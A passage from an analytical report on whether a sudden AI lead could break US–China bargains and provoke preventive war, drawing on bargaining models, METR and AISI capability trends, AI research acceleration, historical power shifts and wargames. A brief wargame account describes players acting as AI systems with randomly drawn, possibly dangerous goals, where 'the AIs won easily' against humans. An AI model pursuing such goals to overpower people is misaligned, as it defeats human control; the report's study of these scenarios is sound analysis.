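| Most it can keep if it waits and the change doesn't happen | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| How sure it must be of the change to attack | 78% | 48% |

The state with AGI needs less certainty because it would gain little by waiting, even if its monopoly survived. The state without AGI could keep much more if its fears proved wrong, and it would be acting on a forecast about a technology that nobody had yet used. But the motive of the state with AGI depends on being able to fight without losing much. If Fearon is right that its rival could still destroy its cities, it would lose much more than 10 percent in a war, and its motive would largely disappear.

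CNAS (2026), a report on American and Chinese choices, divides the contest into four phases: both states pursue AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. States may not know which phase they are in if nobody can observe AGI's arrival or if it doesn't arrive all at once. A government might then fear losing a monopoly it never had, or fail to realise that its rival had already caught up.

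Jack Clark, who writes Import AI, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they persuade leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful, they may also make a preventive attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues observe that leaders who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to start a war over it, but are also likely to underestimate the danger of losing control of AI.

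Rendall and colleagues also doubt that leaders would have strong evidence of a threat, though a visible intelligence explosion in a rival's AI could change that. They compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could also lead to war, with fear of falling behind as only one of several causes. Even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make each side quicker to use force once a crisis had begun.

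### One slow and one fast scenario

To connect takeoff speed to the bargaining conditions, we have to assume how much an AI lead would change the odds of winning a war. Suppose two states start with even odds and AI raises one state's chance of winning to 90 percent. In the fast scenario, this takes one year, which could happen if a software intelligence explosion gave the leader usable weapons almost immediately. In the slow scenario, it takes ten years, and the chance rises four percentage points a year as companies and armed forces adopt AI.

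A bargain must fail if the rising state's future chance of winning, discounted to today, is greater than its present chance plus d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the pie that fighting would destroy. With a discount factor of 0.96, the discounted chance in the fast scenario is 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.86. In the slow scenario, it is 0.52 after one year and 0.60 after ten. The threshold is 0.55 if d is 5 percent, 0.75 if it is 20 percent and 1.17 if it is 40 percent.

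If the states looked only one year ahead, the bargain would seem safe in the slow scenario at all three levels of destruction. Over the full ten years, it breaks down when fighting would destroy 5 percent. In the fast scenario, it breaks down at both 5 and 20 percent, and looking further ahead doesn't change this because the whole shift happens in the first year.

Those results assume that the declining state gets the best possible terms. The table also covers the case where the rising state sets the terms and offers the declining state only what it would get from war.

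| Scenario | Fighting destroys 5% | Fighting destroys 20% | Fighting destroys 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, declining state sets the terms | breaks | breaks | a deal is possible |
| Slow, declining state sets the terms | breaks | a deal is possible | a deal is possible |
| Fast, rising state sets the terms | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Slow, rising state sets the terms | breaks | breaks | a deal is possible |

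A slow shift is safer in some cases, but it does not make every agreement workable. The 5 percent column could describe a limited attack that permanently ended the rival's programme. War between nuclear powers belongs in the last column or beyond it. There, the agreement fails in the fast scenario only if the rising state can dictate the terms.

The protection that the destructiveness of war gives an agreement could disappear if AI also made later coercion less destructive. Suppose a war now would destroy 40 percent of the pie, but a year later the leader could coerce its rival while destroying only 10 percent. Even if the declining state set the terms, waiting would give it at most 0.22 of the pie per year, compared with 0.30 from fighting now. If the same change took ten years, waiting could give it up to 0.46, and a deal would again be possible.

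Slow military adoption can turn a fast takeoff into a slower shift in power. If armed forces took five years to realise the same 40-point gain, the discounted chance would be 0.73. This is just below the level at which the bargain breaks down when fighting would destroy 20 percent and the declining state sets the terms. The states could therefore still reach a deal, even if laboratories were advancing as quickly as in the fast scenario.

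The size of the military effect matters even more. If AI research accelerates just as quickly, but nuclear forces survive and the leader's chance of winning rises only from 50 to 52 percent, a deal is possible in every column, whoever sets the terms. In the fast scenario, with a cost of 20 percent and the declining state setting the terms, the bargain fails only if the chance of winning rises by more than 28 percentage points. Two governments could therefore agree on how fast AI will improve and still disagree about whether an agreement can last, if one expects a 20-point gain and the other expects 40.

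## Measured AI progress and the length of leads

Researchers measure how quickly AI systems improve on tests and how long rivals take to match the leader. These figures help estimate how quickly a power shift could happen and how long it could last, but they are a poor guide to its size.

### How fast AI systems improve

METR measures AI systems by their time horizon, the length of task they can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, runs each model on every task six times, and fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and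 a computer can score the results.

In January 2026, METR (2026) published three doubling times for the time horizons of leading models: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. These estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. With METR's previous set, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the same approach for hacking tasks, with a stricter standard of 80 percent success. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months, estimated in February 2026. Three months earlier, the institute's estimate was 8 months.

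| Measurement | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks, 50% success | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, software tasks, 50% success | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, software tasks, 50% success | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| AISI's calculation from METR's data, 80% success | since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
| AISI, cyber tasks, 80% success | since late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |

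If the best system can complete 12-hour tasks today, the best system in a year would complete tasks of about 44 hours, roughly a working week, at the slowest of these rates. At the fastest, it would complete tasks of more than 200 hours, or five working weeks. Negotiators who choose different starting dates for the trend could therefore disagree greatly about how much change an agreement has to withstand.

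The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reanalyzed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all tasks equally raises or lowers every model's horizon without changing the trend. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most capable people, but there was no data to test this.

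The Epoch Capabilities Index covers a wider range of abilities. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together, so new results can slightly change older models' scores. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 17 percent faster, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). However, a steady rise in points can accompany exponential growth in time horizons, because the two scales measure different things.

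### Why METR's longest estimates are unreliable

To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Its January set had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January estimate for the previous version, released two and a half months earlier, was also 5.3 hours. Compared with that estimate, the interval allows anything from no improvement to a twelvefold one. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May, METR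 added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar, and that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if it required 80 or 95 percent success. That may be true for METR, but AISI requires 80 percent and its longest cyber tasks are no longer hard enough either. Mythos Preview completed all six of them on every attempt. Marcus has a stronger argument that a software test can't establish what an AI system can do in other fields.

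METR has since tried to make its tests harder. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that the models do worse when a task requires judgment. For example, when METR had the models design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. If choosing what to investigate remains a human job, research will accelerate less than the coding results suggest.

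Results from everyday work also look weaker than benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI agents can handle inside those companies are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He adds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon for internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

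### Whether sudden gains are real

Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did much better on AISI's cyber tasks than either of AISI's earlier trends predicted. AISI could not say whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Marcus notes that Mythos was close to the trend on Epoch's broader index. So the jump may have been real in hacking and programming without extending to AI abilities in general.

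Some sudden gains come from the way a test counts success. AISI also runs "cyber ranges", in which a model must carry out a whole attack on a small, undefended network that it has already entered. One range has 32 steps, so a gradual improvement in skill can look like a sudden jump in completed attacks. If a model had an independent 90 percent chance of completing each step, it would finish the attack about 3 percent of the time. That would rise to 19 percent of the time at 95 percent per step, and to more than half the time at 98 percent.

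But that leap would be real to the network's owner, who cares whether the attack succeeds. So a smooth trend in an underlying ability does not rule out a capability threshold. Test results can also overstate a model's capability, because a high score on an undefended network does not show that the model could defeat active defenders.

Test settings can produce jumps too. AISI limits each attempt on its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. A government could see a large lead where none existed if it compared one rival's system under a tight limit with another's under a loose one.

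New abilities can also appear without a new product. A later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the second of AISI's two cyber ranges, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Rivals who watched only for new releases would have missed the change.

### Leads between companies and between states

AI companies' leads over one another are now short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted little more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

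Such changes can be small or hard to verify. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, it claimed a score 5.5 percentage points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. But IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

The United States' lead over China has lasted much longer. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. Because the companies overtaking one another have all been American, the seven-week figure does not indicate how soon China might take the lead. It does suggest that no single American company could count on being the one its government relied on.

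The gap for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, is smaller. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. The four-month and seven-month figures can differ because the best score rises in steps. If a leader releases a much stronger model just after a rival has matched its old one, the rival is suddenly far behind in ability even though it trails by only a short time.

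In cybersecurity, how far Chinese models lag behind the frontier depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on harder offensive tasks, it did better than GLM-5.2 and still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. The Decoder suggests that distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain the gap. If so, Chinese developers may be catching up faster on ordinary benchmarks than in the abilities that matter most in a conflict.

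Benchmarks may also make a follower seem closer to the leader than it is, because developers can tune their models to do well on particular tests. None of these lags measures computing power, which also limits how much research or hacking a country's models can do.

### Signs that research is accelerating

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently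 meet" the threshold.

METR studied AI R&D acceleration inside Anthropic from August to October, with access to internal test scores, computing data and staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as they did before October 2025. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Its scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since that date, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

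On these figures, Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. But the doubling is far from certain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Part of Anthropic's gain may therefore have come from catching up with competitors. METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison than it should.

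Doubling the pace of overall AI progress would require a much larger increase in what researchers get done. Cotra reasons that progress comes from both computing power and better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Software progress needs both labour and experiments, and if the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. She estimates that labour would have to rise about tenfold today, because ideas become harder to find as research speeds up.

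In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported working about 12 times as fast with the best internal model. This is close to the gain that Cunningham and colleagues calculated a self-sustaining loop would need, but their figure was for an older model, and a stronger one would have to provide a larger gain. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised an Anthropic risk report for concluding too much from a small staff survey.

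Evidence from OpenAI suggests smaller gains. *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 to 46 percent. Success varied from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing some kinds of code. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of the team to keep the agents for three months. Taken literally, that means 60 percent of the team with agents is worth the whole team without them, a gain of about 1.7 times rather than 12. The true figure could be higher, because people may be reluctant to give up colleagues.

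METR also had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved many times. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did best with up to $10,000 per attempt, one speeding it up by about 1 percent and the other by about 1.5 percent, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 on each 1 percent gain. Both models are weaker than the ones Anthropic now uses internally, so this test doesn't contradict the newer findings.

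### Why today's short leads may not last

By the earlier calculations, a seven-month lead gives the weaker state little reason to fight if it is sure to recover. But China's lag has persisted, because by the time China reaches the present American level some months later, the United States has moved on.

Whether a seven-month lag matters depends on how capable the weaker state's AI must be to keep it secure. If it needs only enough AI to protect its nuclear forces, it is exposed for seven months and then safe. If it must match its rival's latest system, any lag leaves it exposed.

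Automated research could also widen the gap much more than the published lag would show. Suppose the American lead is seven months, and American progress then doubles in speed while Chinese progress does not. A year later, China would need 19 months at its own pace to reach the American level. But the published lag would be only nine and a half months, because it is normally measured as the time since American models were as good as China's latest ones. People who relied on that figure would be reassured even though the lead was growing quickly.

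Comparisons of released models could miss part of the change. Anthropic has three internal models that are better than any public one, and it finished training them between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone who looked only at public models could still believe that progress had kept its old pace, apart from one step up with Mythos. If American developers held back their best models for four months and Chinese developers released theirs at once, a measured Chinese lag of seven months would mean an actual lag of eleven. The actual lag would be three months if Chinese developers held theirs back for four months and American developers released at once.

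Keeping models internal would also make them harder to imitate, and outside inspection might not show how far ahead the leader was. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Inspectors under an international agreement would face the same difficulty.

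## What past power shifts show

Unlike tests of AI systems, the historical record can show what governments do when they expect a rival to overtake them. Political scientists have used it to examine whether large or fast power shifts lead to war.

Powell measured how much the balance of power between pairs of great powers changed each year from 1816 to 1990. The largest yearly change was 6.8 percent. Among pairs that were not at war, only about one in 137 had a change of more than 5 percent in a year.

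These figures are why he thought economic growth was too slow to cause preventive war. Suppose the largest shift on record, a 6.8 percent change in the balance of power, moves the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points. It would then break a bargain between patient states only if war destroyed less than about 6 percent of what they were dividing. If war would destroy a fifth, the shift would have to exceed 25 points, almost four times the largest on record.

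This reasoning considers each year separately, but a declining state may also care how much power it will eventually lose through a long series of small shifts. It also assumes that a state's odds of winning change in proportion to its resources, which may not hold if a small gain in resources ruins an opponent's war plan.

### Observed and expected shifts

Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, tested whether a motive for preventive war makes war more likely. The motive was common but had no consistent effect on the probability of war. Even if a motive is present before most wars, it explains little if it is just as common between states that stay at peace.

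Lemke's result is evidence against the idea that any decline is dangerous. It is weaker evidence against Powell's condition, which implies that most declines are too small to cause a war, because a test of whether the motive exists would group those small declines with the few large ones.

Data on the shifts that happened also leave out shifts that war prevented. Suppose everyone expects a state's chance of winning a war to rise from 0.5 to 0.7, but its rival attacks and defeats it before the rise. The data will show a war and no rise, although fear of the rise caused the war.

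Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tried to avoid this by estimating what leaders could have expected. They used a statistical model of states' future power to calculate each state's expected chance of winning a future war. They found that a higher expected chance made an attack by the other state more likely, as the theory of preventive war predicts.

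This is better evidence for the theory than a correlation with observed shifts, but a statistical forecast is only a proxy for what leaders believed. Like the estimates in *Peaceful Uncertainty*, it would probably miss a sudden technological jump. A positive relationship also doesn't show that there is a threshold, because it could appear whether the danger grows steadily or rises sharply once a shift passes a certain size.

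The master's thesis *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg, 2009) analyzed more than 571,000 observations covering nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, and found that war was more likely when relative power changed faster. It also found that the dissatisfied rising state usually wasn't the one that provoked the war.

A slow shift can be more dangerous overall than a fast one, even if the risk at any given moment is lower, because, as Fogg recognised, it gives states more opportunities to fight. If a fast shift carried a 2 percent risk of war each year for five years, the total risk would be about 10 percent. A slow shift with a 1 percent yearly risk would reach about 18 percent over twenty years.

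The thesis measures power with a standard index of population, industry and military resources. Such an index poorly reflects the power that new weapons add. For example, it has no separate entry for the atomic bomb.

### Twelve shifts between great powers

Dong Sun Lee (2006), in *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, studied a smaller sample and looked at how states planned to fight. He chose twelve pairs of great powers between 1860 and 1945 in which the weaker state's economy changed by at least 20 percent relative to the stronger one's over roughly a decade. Ten of the twelve pairs went to war.

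Lee argues that the outcome depends mainly on the declining state's military strategy. A state with an attrition strategy expects to wear its enemy down in a series of battles with heavy losses. One with a manoeuvre strategy expects to win quickly and with few losses by getting behind the enemy's army and cutting its communications.

| Declining state's strategy | Declining state started a war | Rising state started a war | Peace |
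|---|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attrition | 1 | 4 | 2 |

The five attackers with manoeuvre strategies were France in 1870, Japan in 1904 and 1941, and Germany in 1914 and 1941. Lee also expected declining states with attrition strategies to stay at peace, but only two did, Britain as the United States grew and Russia as Germany grew in the 1870s and 1880s. Overall, the theory correctly predicted seven of the twelve outcomes, including who attacked, while three competing theories each predicted between two and four.

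A manoeuvre strategy lowers the expected losses from conflict. It also enlarges the coming shift in power, because the rising state can fill the gaps in its defences as it grows, and the declining state then loses its plan as well as its relative strength. The declining state also has to keep the plan secret, so the rising state is likely to underestimate its opponent and offer too little to keep the peace.

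This helps to explain how slow economic change could lead to war. If one of two equal economies becomes 20 percent larger than the other, its share of their combined output rises from 50 to just under 55 percent. Spread over ten years, that shift is far too small to break most bargains. But it could change the odds of winning a war by much more if it made a promising war plan unworkable. Germany's plan in 1914 relied on defeating France before Russia could fully mobilise, and new Russian railways were reducing the time available.

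A plan to disable a rival's AI programme with a cyberattack would also be cheap, depend on surprise, and stop working once the rival improved its defences. If Lee is right, a declining state with such a plan would be more dangerous than one that could only prepare for a long contest.

His evidence is thinner than the count of ten wars suggests, because four belong to the First World War and four to the Second, leaving only four separate conflicts. Germany in 1914 appears as a declining state against Russia and a rising one against France and Britain, so fear of decline relative to Russia may also explain its attack in the west. The sample has no pairs of states whose relative power stayed steady, so it can't show how much the shifts raised the risk of war. In all ten war cases, the period studied ends in the year the war began.

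Kim and Morrow (1992), in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, also emphasise the losses from fighting. In their model, war during a power shift is more likely when states expect to lose little by fighting, and they argue that no state starts a war it expects to be long and bloody. They say the great wars began as smaller ones and grew when other powers joined in, as happened after Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in 1914. The threat of a destructive war between AI powers would therefore protect an agreement only if leaders foresaw how destructive the war would be, and a government that expected its sabotage to stay limited might not foresee this.

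Kim and Morrow's statistical analysis also shows that measures of a state's strength must include its allies. A declining state can make up for some of its losses by finding new allies, so comparing only the two countries' own resources may exaggerate the shift in power between them.

### Approaching the nuclear threshold

Nuclear programmes resemble the feared AI shift more closely than economic growth does, because completing a weapon can change the balance of power abruptly. According to a 2011 commentary by Levy, limited shifts most often lead to preventive action when they cross a military threshold, and the nuclear threshold is the most important.

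A cross-national study published by the Rising Powers Initiative found that a state's risk of being attacked rises as it gets closer to having nuclear weapons, especially in territorial disputes. Once it has them, the risk falls sharply. This fits the idea that the motive to attack peaks shortly before a threshold. However, the risk does not fall below that of states that never sought nuclear weapons. States with dangerous enemies may be more likely both to seek the bomb and to be attacked, so the programme may not account for the whole increase.

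If a large initial imbalance makes preventive conflict more likely, as Schub finds, the years just after the Second World War should have been especially dangerous.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. No other case comes as close to a sudden, large and temporary lead. Since the Soviet Union was bound to catch up, the United States had a motive to use its lead before it faded.

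The United States first proposed an agreement, the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto over punishments for violators.

Both sequences left one side exposed. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union had to stop its programme while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have kept the knowledge of how to make them even after disarming. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. This is a commitment problem, although mistrust and disagreements about inspection would have made a deal difficult anyway. The Soviet Union meanwhile continued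 its secret programme.

Some Americans favoured preventive war against the Soviet Union. In August 1950, when the United States had lost its nuclear monopoly but was still far ahead, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace. The administration disowned the idea.

One explanation for American restraint is moral. Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* quotes President Truman calling preventive wars "weapons of dictators". It also cites NSC-68, a government strategy paper from 1950, which said that many Americans would find the idea repugnant. NSC-68 was secret, so the objection wasn't merely meant for the public. But both statements came after the first Soviet nuclear test, so they are only indirect evidence about the years of American nuclear monopoly. The norm also wasn't absolute, since the United States launched a preventive war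 against Iraq in 2003.

Military weakness is another possible explanation. The United States had about 13 bombs in 1947 and about 50 in 1948. In May 1949, a committee of American officers led by Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would neither force a surrender by itself nor stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

This fits the bargaining model well. Suppose the monopoly raised the American chance of winning by 20 percentage points. A patient government would then have gained from fighting to keep that advantage only if the war destroyed less than about 17 percent of what was at stake. A new war across Europe could easily have destroyed more.

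The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one that August. A government that believes a power shift is several years away feels less pressure to act, but it can also miss its last chance to act before the shift.

The US nuclear monopoly didn't prevent Soviet challenges either. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, and the United States responded with an airlift. *Tempting Fate* (Avey 2019) includes the crisis in a study of why states without nuclear weapons confront states that have them. A reviewer in *Book Review Roundtable Tempting Fate* is persuaded by the book's argument that weaker conventional forces can even be an advantage in such a dispute, because a nuclear power has little reason to use its nuclear weapons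 against an opponent that can't threaten its survival.

Moral objections to war and the heavy losses expected from it could each explain the peace in this case, so the case can't show which mattered more. This matters for AI because, if an AI lead let a state disable its rival with few deaths, the prospect of heavy losses would no longer hold it back, and the moral objections might weaken too.

### Shifts that never enter the data

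Some of the most important power shifts are missing from the record because states prevented them. When the threat of attack deters a visible build-up, as Debs and Monteiro describe in *When do power shifts lead to war*, neither the shift nor a war occurs. An agreement to limit a build-up also keeps a shift out of the record.

The effect on the statistics can be large. Suppose 100 states could each gain a dangerous advantage, and 80 hold back because of a threat or a bargain. If the other 20 go ahead and 5 of them end up at war, the observed risk of war is 25 percent, but the risk across all 100 states is 5 percent. Someone who looked only at completed shifts would greatly overestimate how often bargains fail. Successful preventive wars cause the opposite error, because they stop the shift from happening and so don't appear among completed shifts.

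Even after a preventive war, it is hard to know how large a shift in power it prevented. *Shifting power, interstate war, and domestic politics* (Wolford and Masumura, 2025) examines Japan's victory over Russia in 1905. Japanese leaders claimed to have prevented a serious danger, but anger at the peace treaty led to riots and the fall of the government. In the paper's model, leaders can't credibly tell the public how much danger a preventive war has removed. Historians who rely on those leaders' statements have similar trouble judging the danger.

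Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, argues that the motive for preventive war depends on how fast leaders expect their state to decline, how far behind they expect it to fall and how likely they think a future war is. Two governments facing the same measured shift could therefore have very different reasons to attack if their leaders' expectations differ.

The historical record is most useful for slow AI scenarios. A gain of four percentage points a year, as in the earlier ten-year example, is within the range of yearly changes that Powell found, though few pairs of great powers shifted even that fast. The one-year scenario, with a gain of 40 points, would be about six times the largest yearly change he found. Nuclear weapons may have shifted power that abruptly, but the United States took years to build them in useful numbers and had only a handful when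 its rivals learned that they existed.

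## What wargames and surveys show about expectations

A state decides whether to keep an agreement based on the power shift it expects, which may differ greatly from the one that occurs. In the running example, where war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a patient state will break a bargain if it expects its rival's chance of winning to rise by more than 25 percentage points. A government that expects a rise of 40 points when the true figure is 5 will attack unnecessarily. If it expects 5 and the true figure is 40, it will keep the agreement and lose most of its bargaining power before it realizes its mistake.

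In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger argues that the race makes countries unpredictable because so much depends on what they expect, and that some of their fears about AGI are self-induced. Historians can search archives for what past leaders expected, but evidence of what leaders expect from AI has to come from games, surveys and public statements.

### How players behave in AI wargames

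Intelligence Rising, a game first developed in 2018, simulates a race to advanced AI among four or more governments and technology companies. People who had run 43 games over four years reported that players generally made wide use of cyber operations, especially for spying, that the companies usually ended up racing each other, and that cooperation was a major challenge. But several teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, so there was typically more than one winner.

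That last result is only weak evidence against assuming that a race must end with one state in control, because the rules determine how quickly a team that is behind can catch up. The patterns also come from the recollections of the people who ran the games, and words such as "often" and "generally" can't be turned into rates of sabotage or attack.

The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which people play governments, AI companies, safety researchers and the AI systems themselves. One participant compared two of them. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the players thought realistic. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government was the worried and competent one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable.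 The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts would, and the AIs won easily. The participant thought the outcomes differed because China had much less leverage than the United States.

If that is right, a government's desire for restraint matters less than its ability to make others hold back, and an agreement depends most on what the leading state expects. But each version was played only once. The player in charge of the AIs also drew the AIs' goals at random from a set that included harmless and dangerous ones, so the humans may have been luckier in the first game.

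Chance and improvisation affect other games too. In one role-played scenario, a military attack failed, but a Chinese-led coalition used its cyber power to gain a decisive strategic advantage, leaving the United States with an ineffective government and close to collapse. China then spent years checking its AI before deploying it fully, and a roll of a ten-sided die determined that the AI was safe. According to the write-up, the organisers should also have used dice to decide whether a company could keep its AGI project secret. With a different roll, the same decisions could have seemed to show the dangers of Chinese caution or American secrecy.

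In the seven games described in RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, the scenario had China exploit American anger over AI and then physically attack AI infrastructure. Because the attack was part of the scenario, the games can't show how likely China is to attack. They are more informative about the response. Players struggled to work out who was responsible and choose a reply quickly enough to be useful. The breakout calculations assumed that states need months to detect a breach and respond, and difficulties like these would add to the delay.

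### How beliefs about timing change the advice

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises give the most direct evidence on how beliefs affect choices. Participants act as senior American officials, and a simulated national security adviser leads them towards a recommendation for the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of one scenario. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company was asking for government support because it had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI.

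Participants disagreed about whether being first would bring a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would favoured a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could help American AI at the expense of stability with China. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI.

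The summary of the exercises leaves out how many participants held each view and what each group finally recommended. It is also hard to tell whether the beliefs caused the advice. Someone who already favoured confrontation with China might find it easier to believe that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. To find out, researchers could randomly assign different forecasts to groups and keep everything else the same.

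RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game about when competitors would use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other's AI programmes. Its designers want to learn how beliefs about the pace of AI development affect the risks players will take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. They call their results initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so the results are ideas to test, not estimates of how often states would attack. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes an earlier game that covers a wider range of problems, including how national leaders fit AGI into their economies and societies.

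RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a formal model that suggests why beliefs about timing might matter so much. In the model, two states first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Until AGI arrives, they then repeatedly choose whether to comply with an agreement, race openly or cheat in secret. Verification becomes less effective as the states come to believe AGI is near, because they have less time left to punish cheating.

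For example, suppose that cheating is worth 20 units to a state, that its rival takes six months to discover it, and that the rival then withdraws cooperation worth one unit a month until AGI arrives. A state that expects AGI in three years would expect to lose 30 units by cheating, so it complies. If it expects AGI in 18 months, it would expect to lose only 12, so it cheats. It would do so even if AGI were actually ten years away, because its choice depends on its forecast.

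One partial remedy in the model is to attach penalties or rewards to what happens after AGI arrives. RAND advises states to create these arrangements early, while they can still punish a rival for breaking them. Fear of a shared catastrophe also deters some cheating, but a state tempted to cheat just to get ahead will be deterred only if it expects its rival to find out.

### The limits of a small number of games

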